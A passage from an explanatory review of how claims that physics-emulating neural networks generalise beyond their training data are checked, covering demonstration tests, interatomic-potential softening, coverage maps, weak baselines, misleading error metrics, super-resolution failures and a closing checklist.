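| Speed $q_1$ | 0.5–2.0 | 0.5–2.0 | 39.33% | 3.66% | 9% |
| Speed $q_1$ | 0.5–2.0 | 0.45–0.5 | 45.52% | 5.01% | 11% |
| Speed $q_1$ | 0.5–2.0 | 2.0–2.2 | 31.95% | 3.80% | 12% |
| Height of the starting pulse | 0.8–1.5 | 1.50–1.57 | 31.66% | 3.88% | 12% |
| Height of the starting pulse | 0.8–1.5 | 1.57–1.65 | 30.95% | 4.18% | 14% |
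| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky constant $\beta$ | 0.070–0.085 | 0.070–0.085 | 29.23% | 4.39% | 15% |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky constant $\beta$ | 0.070–0.085 | 0.085–0.100 | 17.70% | 4.63% | 26% |
| Time in Kuramoto–Sivashinsky | 2.505–3.000 | 3.002–3.100 | 28.77% | 2.90% | 10% |
| Time in Kuramoto–Sivashinsky | 2.505–3.000 | 3.005–3.250 | 30.52% | 6.62% | 22% |

The rows for pulse height and time come from separately trained networks. The errors barely rise outside the training range, but some of those tests were easier. For the constant $\beta$, the coarse solutions were much more accurate outside the range than inside it, and the network removed a smaller share of their error. This may be partly because the network makes an error of a few percent on any problem.

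The steps outside the range were also modest in physical terms. In Li and colleagues' version of the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a wave that fits $k$ times around the loop grows at the rate $k^2-\beta k^4$. The same three waves therefore grow for every $\beta$ from 0.070 to 0.100. A $\beta$ above 0.111 would leave only two growing waves and be a much better test. A pulse that travels at constant speed without smoothing goes around the loop 4.4 times when $q_1=2.2$ and 1.4 times when $q_1=0.7$. It ends in the same place both times, so the training range already covers the accurate answer for that family.

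In a related test, the researchers split the operators into two groups and added taller pulses or later times to the training data of only one group. Prediction error for the other group fell from 4.18% to 3.65% with the tallest pulses and from 6.62% to 5.08% over the longer time interval. The effect resembles FourCastNet's learning across ocean basins, though the gain here is smaller.

### Wrong demonstrations

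A network could reach a low error by applying the same correction to everything, without learning anything from its demonstrations. To check for this, Li and colleagues replaced the demonstrations with ones from another operator. In a second version, they kept the coarse solutions and replaced only the accurate ones. They also ran tests on the Korteweg–de Vries equation, which describes waves in shallow water, and on the flow of ice sheets.

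| Problem | Correct demonstrations | Demonstrations from another operator | Only the accurate solutions from another operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight families | 3.66% | 11.52% | 11.28% |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky | 4.39% | 52.10% | 127.28% |
| Korteweg–de Vries | 3.33% | 3.88% | 4.12% |
| Ice sheets | 1.15% | 1.49% | – |

In the eight families, the wrong demonstrations tripled the error, so the network was using them. One correct demonstration was nearly enough, with an error of 3.88%. For shallow-water waves and ice sheets, the wrong demonstrations made little difference, so most of the improvement over the coarse solutions must have come from a correction that works for nearly every operator in the training distribution. The network also used information about the particular operator, as Li and colleagues conclude.

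The large effect for the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation is harder to interpret. The correct demonstrations came from the same simulation as the question, at other times within a short interval, so they included accurate snapshots from shortly before or after the state the network had to predict. Demonstrations from another operator removed those snapshots as well as the information about $\beta$. Demonstrations from the same operator but a different simulation would separate these two effects. If the error stayed near 4%, the network would have learned about the equation from its context. If it rose towards 50%, the network would mostly have been filling in between snapshots.

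### From crystals to liquids and reactions

MACE-MP-0 emulates quantum-mechanical calculations of the forces between atoms. Its developers trained it on about 150,000 inorganic crystals, then used it to simulate liquids, molecules, chemical reactions and a small protein. They reported stable simulations with at least qualitative and sometimes quantitative accuracy.

This kind of transfer differs from Panda's because the law stays the same. Quantum mechanics governs both a crystal and a glass of water, and the emulator's input specifies which atoms are present and where they are. MACE-MP-0 therefore needs no demonstrations, but its approximation must be good for arrangements of atoms that are rare or absent in crystals. It computes the total energy as a sum of contributions from individual atoms, each of which depends on the atoms nearby. A liquid whose overall structure is unlike a crystal's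 may still consist largely of neighbourhoods that resemble ones in the training data. To tell whether a success comes from recombining familiar neighbourhoods, researchers have to compare the neighbourhoods as well as the names of the materials.

However, Deng, Persson, Ceder and colleagues (2024) found a consistent error in MACE-MP-0 and two similar emulators, M3GNet and CHGNet. *Overcoming systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials by fine-tuning* reports that all three predicted energies and forces that were too low when tested on surfaces, defects, vibrations, the movement of ions through solids and other high-energy states. The researchers call this softening because the simulated materials behave as if the springs between their atoms were too weak.

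If an atom moves a small distance $x$ from its resting position, the energy rises by about

$$E=\tfrac12 kx^2$$

and the force pulling it back is $kx$, where $k$ is the stiffness, or curvature, of the energy surface. An emulator whose $k$ is 20% too low makes energies and forces 20% too low, and vibrations about 11% too slow. Some consequences are much larger. If an ion must cross an energy barrier of 0.5 electronvolts and the emulator makes it 0.4, the ion will cross nearly 50 times too often at room temperature.

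Deng and colleagues trace the error to the training data, which consist mostly of atoms near their resting positions, where $x$ is small and a wrong $k$ barely changes the energy. They also found that further training with a single additional data point could effectively correct the softening. This is strong evidence that the error is systematic, because one example could not repair many unrelated mistakes. The emulators had apparently learned roughly the right shape for the energy surface but made it too shallow. One well-chosen example can fix a single scale factor, just as one hot spot could fix the weights on the heated rod.

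High-energy states therefore differed from the training data even when the material was an ordinary crystal. Later training sets, such as Meta's OMat24, deliberately include many distorted structures. This addresses the cause that Deng and colleagues identified and should reduce the softening in emulators trained on them. However, when a newer emulator handles high-energy states well, this may not show that it can handle states unlike its training data, because its training set may include many of them.

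## How claims of out-of-distribution success are checked

A sceptical reader of a claim that an emulator succeeded outside its training data should first check whether those data really excluded the test cases. If they did not, the other checks matter little. The reader should then examine the baseline, what the error measure leaves out, and whether success under one change of conditions is evidence about performance under another.

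### Whether the test was outside the training data

Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, tested models that predict a material's formation energy, the energy gained or lost when it forms from its elements. The correct values came from quantum-mechanical calculations. For each test, the researchers withheld every material with some feature, such as a particular element, a row of the periodic table or a type of crystal symmetry, and trained on the rest. Three databases, the largest with about a million materials, gave them more than 700 tests. One of their measures of accuracy was

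$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i(y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i(y_i-\bar y)^2}$$

where $y_i$ is the correct value for material $i$, $\hat y_i$ the prediction and $\bar y$ the average of the correct values. A perfect model scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0.

Most of the tests were easier than they sound. When the researchers withheld one element at a time from the Materials Project database, the graph network ALIGNN scored above 0.95 for 85% of the elements. XGBoost, which combines many simple decision trees, did so for 68%. Both models describe an element by properties such as its electronegativity and its place in the periodic table, and a withheld element's properties usually fall between those of elements in the training data. A language model that treats an element's symbol as just another word did worst in most of these tests. The tests that withheld a crystal symmetry were easier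 still, because a slight distortion can change a crystal's symmetry class while barely changing its structure.

To find out which tests really went beyond the training data, Li and colleagues measured coverage. They took the list of numbers by which a trained network represents each material and used a method called UMAP to turn it into a point on a two-dimensional map, where similar materials mostly end up close together. They then estimated how densely the training materials fill each part of the map:

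$$\hat p(z)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}K(z-z_i)$$

Here $z$ is the position of a test material, the $z_i$ are the positions of the $n$ training materials, and $K$ is a bell-shaped function that is highest where two positions coincide. A test material counted as covered if the density at its position was above 0.001.

By this measure, materials with up to four elements covered 92% of those with five or more. Testing on the more complex materials therefore mostly required interpolation, although Merchant and colleagues had presented success on them as an ability that emerges in large networks. ALIGNN's error was even lower than on an ordinary test. The test that withheld oxygen compounds from training was much harder. In the JARVIS database, 87% of these compounds lay outside the covered region, and predictions for them had an $R^2$ close to 0, while predictions for some of those inside it had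 an $R^2$ above 0.9.

Extra data also had different effects inside and outside the region covered by the training set. For materials with five or more elements, the error fell steadily as the training set grew. For hydrogen compounds, increasing the training set from 10,000 to a million materials without hydrogen made the error about five times larger. Steady improvement with more data of the same kind therefore suggests that the test cases were inside the covered region. It doesn't prove this, because Adcock and colleagues showed that more data can also reduce errors outside the training range if the target is smooth enough.

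Coverage maps have weaknesses. The density did not track the error perfectly, researchers have to choose the threshold, and a two-dimensional map can put dissimilar materials next to each other. The network under test also produces the positions, so if it placed a material unlike any in its training data close to the training materials, that material would look covered. The maps describe only the inputs, so they can't reveal a change in the rule, such as a new equation.

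Still, almost any measurement of how well the training data cover the test cases is better than just labeling those cases out-of-distribution. *PDEInvBench* (2026), a benchmark for inferring an equation's parameters from its solutions, includes data on flow through porous material. One of the out-of-distribution sets for this problem consists of cases in which a single summary number is more than 1.5 standard deviations from the average. In a bell curve, about 13% of cases are that far out. A material with an unusual share of permeable spots may still consist of the same kinds of small patches as the others, so it might not test a network with local rules on anything new.

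Test information can also leak into training. According to *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*, leakage has caused errors in dozens of scientific fields and affected hundreds of papers. Scenario contamination in climate emulators is a related problem. Braun, Raible and Huber (2026) describe an indirect case of leakage in *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management*. Researchers built known laws of metal fatigue into their model but fitted the constants in those laws to the whole dataset before setting aside the test cases, so the built-in physics already contained information about the test answers.

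### Whether the baseline was strong

A baseline can reveal that a test was easy, as XGBoost's results did. It can also show whether an emulator is worth using at all. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviewed 82 papers that compared the speed of learned solvers for fluid equations with that of standard numerical methods. Of these, 76 claimed that the learned solver did better.

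McGreivy and Hakim applied two rules to the 76 papers. The first is to compare methods at equal accuracy or equal running time. Researchers often time an emulator against the accurate solver that produced its training data, but a solver also runs much faster at lower accuracy, so without this rule it can appear many times faster than itself. The second rule is to compare against an efficient method for the same equation. Of the 76 papers, 60 (79%) broke at least one rule, 2 were doubtful and 14 passed. McGreivy and Hakim generally gave papers the benefit of the doubt, so borderline cases probably did not inflate the 79%.

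They also repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the standard method did better than the learned one in seven. The paper that introduced the Fourier neural operator reported a speedup of about a thousandfold, which fell to sevenfold against a different solver on a much coarser grid. Another well-known learned solver went from 80 times faster than the standard method to slightly slower. Papers with strong baselines also tended to report smaller gains, so the largest claimed gains are the most suspect.

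Readers may also rarely hear of failures. In McGreivy and Hakim's random sample of papers on learned solvers, 232 abstracts mentioned positive or negative results. Of these, 220 mentioned only positive results and none mentioned only negative ones. They also looked at 60 papers on physics-informed neural networks, which are known to be slower than standard solvers at this kind of problem. Only 5 of these papers gave the relative speed in the abstract, compared with 61 of the 76 papers that claimed an advantage.

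The review doesn't cover every emulator discussed here. Its search ended in April 2023 and excluded weather and climate, and the repeated comparisons focused on simple geometries, where standard solvers perform best. HRES, the usual baseline for weather emulators, is a leading operational model, so it is hardly weak. But *Generative AI in Turbulence* (2026) still warns of inflated claims in its field and blames them partly on researchers from outside the field, who may not know which numerical methods are most efficient.

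A fair comparison should also include the cost of the training data. If $N$ is the number of solver runs in those data, $t$ the cost of training measured in solver runs, $s$ the emulator's speed advantage on each query and $q$ the number of queries, then

$$\text{overall speed-up}=\frac{q}{N+t+q/s}$$

Suppose an emulator is 440 times faster than the solver per query, learned from 1,000 solver runs, and took no time to train. Counting those runs, the overall speed-up is only 1.5 after 1,500 queries and about 80 after 100,000. With fewer than 1,000 queries, it would have been faster to run the solver. *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations* (2026) reports a similar real case from the original Fourier neural operator paper, where a 440-fold speed-up per query shrinks to about 1.5 overall. Out-of-distribution success is valuable in practice partly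 because an emulator that works in a new regime without new training data spreads its initial computing time over more queries.

### What an average error can hide

A wind map might have 10,000 points, 10 of them in a storm with winds of 50 metres per second. Suppose one emulator is off by 0.5 metres per second everywhere else but predicts only 30 in the storm, while a second is off by 1 everywhere, including the storm. The first has the lower average error (0.52 against 1) and also the lower root-mean-square error (0.81 against 1), even though squaring gives large errors more weight. Both scores therefore favour the emulator that underestimates the storm's winds by 20 metres per second.

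An emulator can also score well while violating a conservation law. For example, the average temperature of an insulated rod should never change. If one emulator makes each of 100 points on the rod 0.01 °C too warm at every step, and another makes each point 0.01 °C too warm or too cold at random, their errors have the same average size after one step. A single-step test that measures only this average can't distinguish them. After 1,000 steps, the first has warmed the rod by 10 °C, while the second has typically changed its average temperature by about 0.03 °C. A long rollout would therefore reveal the first emulator's violation, and tracking the total heat would reveal it after one step.

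Scores can also make a model look worse than it is. If every prediction is too high by exactly one standard deviation of the true values, $R^2$ is 0, as if the model had learned nothing, yet subtracting a constant would make it perfect. When Li and colleagues withheld oxygen from the Materials Project, ALIGNN had a poor $R^2$ because it systematically overestimated the energies, but its predictions had a correlation of 0.9 with the correct values. It could still rank materials fairly well, and a simple correction might remove much of the error, as with the softening in MACE-MP-0.

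The choice of test cases also affects how emulators rank. *Learning Where to Simulate* (2026) compares emulators trained on evenly spread cases with others whose training focused on the cases hardest for them. On an evenly spread test set, the second group had a similar or slightly higher average error, but its 99th-percentile error was 1.24 to 1.68 times smaller. On a test set built from hard cases, the average error of the evenly trained emulator for the Navier–Stokes equations more than doubled. An evenly spread test set therefore suits an emulator trained the same way, and may be a poor measure of performance in difficult regimes.

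A test can also miss a failure when its reference solution comes from the solver that produced the training data, because the emulator then scores better for copying that solver's errors, as in Koehler and Thuerey's diffusion example. *The Symbol of the Surrogate* (2026) proposes detecting such copying in trained networks by measuring how the networks change waves of each wavelength.

### Neural operators on finer grids

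Neural operators can take in and produce fields on grids of any resolution. Many papers have reported that a network trained on coarse grids also gives accurate results on finer ones, which they call zero-shot super-resolution. This would save a great deal of computation, because fine simulations require much more of it than coarse ones. Sakarvadia, Hegazy and colleagues (2025) re-examined the claim for the Fourier neural operator on three standard problems in *The False Promise of Zero-Shot Super-Resolution in Machine-Learned Operators*.

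A finer grid has more points and can also represent shorter waves, so Sakarvadia and colleagues tested the two changes separately. A line of 16 points can represent at most 8 waves. A pattern with 10 waves, sampled at those points, looks exactly like one with 6, an effect called aliasing.

To test the effect of grid size alone, the researchers removed the short waves from data on flow through porous material, so that a 16-point grid could represent everything that remained. They then trained a network on that grid and tested it on grids of up to 128 points a side. On the unfamiliar grids, the network added short waves that were in neither the training data nor the test data. To test the effect of the waves alone, they kept a grid of 128 points and varied which waves the data contained. Networks failed when the test data had shorter waves than the training data, and also when the test data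 lacked short waves that were in the training data.

Average error would have partly hidden this failure. Sakarvadia and colleagues report that the loss varied across test grids by a factor of 10 for the Navier–Stokes equations, 2 for the Burgers equation and "1×" for the porous material. The last figure seems to mean that the loss barely changed, although the predicted maps had visible stripes. The failure was much clearer when they divided the error at each wavelength by the true strength of the waves at that wavelength.

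This choice of measure may also explain why Adcock and colleagues got more encouraging results when they gave Fourier neural operators rougher starting states. Short waves usually carry little of a flow's energy, so a network can get them badly wrong while barely changing the total error. That may be acceptable for a single prediction, but it is riskier in a rollout, and the false waves grew from step to step in the Navier–Stokes tests.

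Two proposed remedies did not work. Adding a penalty for violating the governing equation made the networks less accurate, and a design that prevents aliasing could not produce the short waves that a finer grid should show. Training on a mixture of grids worked, even when only a small share of the examples were on fine grids. This is practical, but the finer grid is then part of the training distribution, so the success is no longer zero-shot.

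Theory gives a reason to expect trouble. Subedi and Tewari (2026), in *Is Zero-Shot Super-Resolution Possible in Operator Learning?*, constructed a family of very simple linear operators that a method can learn perfectly on the training grid from one example. On a grid $m$ times finer, however, every method has an average squared error of at least

$$\frac{a^2}{4}\left(1-\frac{1}{m}\right)$$

for some operator in the family, where $a$ is a lower limit on the size of the inputs. More data can't reduce this error, because outputs on the coarse grid contain no information about the points in between. If the outputs are smooth, on the other hand, a value can't be far from its neighbours', and Subedi and Tewari prove that a small error on the coarse grid then limits the error on the finer one. Super-resolution is therefore more plausible for spreading heat than for a flow with shocks. A report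 of success on one equation doesn't establish it as a general ability of neural operators.

### Passing one test and failing another

An emulator may pass a fair test of one kind of shift and still fail under another. Reimers, ElGhawi and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Limitations of Machine Learning Models in Extrapolating to a Changing Climate*, using a simulator whose rule they knew exactly. To calculate how much carbon dioxide plants absorb, it multiplies sunlight, leaf cover, an effect of the carbon dioxide concentration and three factors for stress from cold, dry air and dry soil, then adds random noise. Some of these factors saturate, so once it is warm enough, for example, further warmth makes no difference.

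Each of the four researchers separately built a model to emulate the simulator, without knowing which input was which. One input, wind speed, had no effect. The models were a linear model, a simple neural network, an attention-based network and an LSTM (a network with a memory for sequences). The researchers trained them on the climate from 1850 to the present, at sites in similar climate zones.

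Reimers and colleagues scored the models with the normalised Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, which equals $1/(2-R^2)$. A perfect model scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0.5. All four models scored above 0.9 in cross-validation, where the test cases come from the same data as the training cases, and above 0.7 at sites on other continents. In a changed climate, three of the four scored below 0.6. The researchers call this virtually no skill, which is slightly harsh for a score just under 0.6 (an $R^2$ of about 0.33), although the drop is large.

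Moving to a new continent was probably a smaller change for the models than a few degrees of warming. The sites had similar climates, so most of their weather was probably familiar to the models, whereas a warmer future takes several inputs beyond their earlier range. Most of the models responded to changes in the inputs as though the effect of each factor never leveled off. The LSTM, whose output has a built-in maximum, was the exception in the changed climate. It may have succeeded because its design happened to suit the simulator, without having learned where each factor levels off. The study is a short conference abstract about one simple rule, so the exact scores matter less than the contrast between the tests.

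Success on one shift sometimes indicates how well an emulator will handle another, as Stanley-Clamp and colleagues found for seasons and decades. It is safest to test the shift that matters for the intended use, but researchers in some fields rarely do so. Braun and colleagues reviewed 212 studies that combined machine learning with physical knowledge to detect faults in machines or predict when they will fail. They found that true out-of-distribution generalisation was "almost never targeted directly". Most of the evidence for generalisation came from held-out conditions within the range of the training data. Some studies had also widened that range by adding simulated data, so part of the apparent gain came from better coverage.

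About half of these studies concern lithium-ion batteries or bearings, and few of the models are emulators in the sense used here, so the finding may not apply to weather or cosmology. It is still a reason for caution about the common argument that built-in physics makes a model generalise, which many of the 212 studies made without a test that could have refuted it.

### A short checklist

*REFORMS* (2024) sets out general reporting standards for science that uses machine learning. For a claim that an emulator succeeded outside its training data, these questions are the most useful:

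- Which physical quantities, or combinations of them, went beyond the training data, and for what share of the test cases?
- Did anything derived from the test cases enter the training, including fitted constants and data from earlier pretraining?
- How well did a simple learned model do on the same cases, and how well did an efficient solver do at equal accuracy or cost?
- Does the reference come from observations or a more accurate solver, or only from the solver that supplied the training data?
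- How large are the errors at the peaks, in conserved totals, at each wavelength and at the end of a long rollout?
- Do networks trained from different random starting numbers all succeed?
- Which other shifts did the researchers try, and where did the emulator fail?

A claim of "flawless" success would have to satisfy all of these, with errors no larger than the uncertainty of the reference itself. It would also need many independent tests. If an emulator passes $n$ of them without a failure, the highest failure rate $p$ that is still reasonably compatible with this record (at the usual 95% level) satisfies

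$$(1-p)^n=0.05$$

For 20 storms, $p$ is about 14%, and lowering it to 1% takes about 300 storms. Even then, the limit applies only to the kind of case the researchers tested. They would also have to search for the hardest cases, as *Learning Where to Simulate* does, because failures may occur in only a small part of the possible conditions. A claim with stated limits, such as D3M's errors of 2.5% to 3.9% in four altered universes, is much easier to check.
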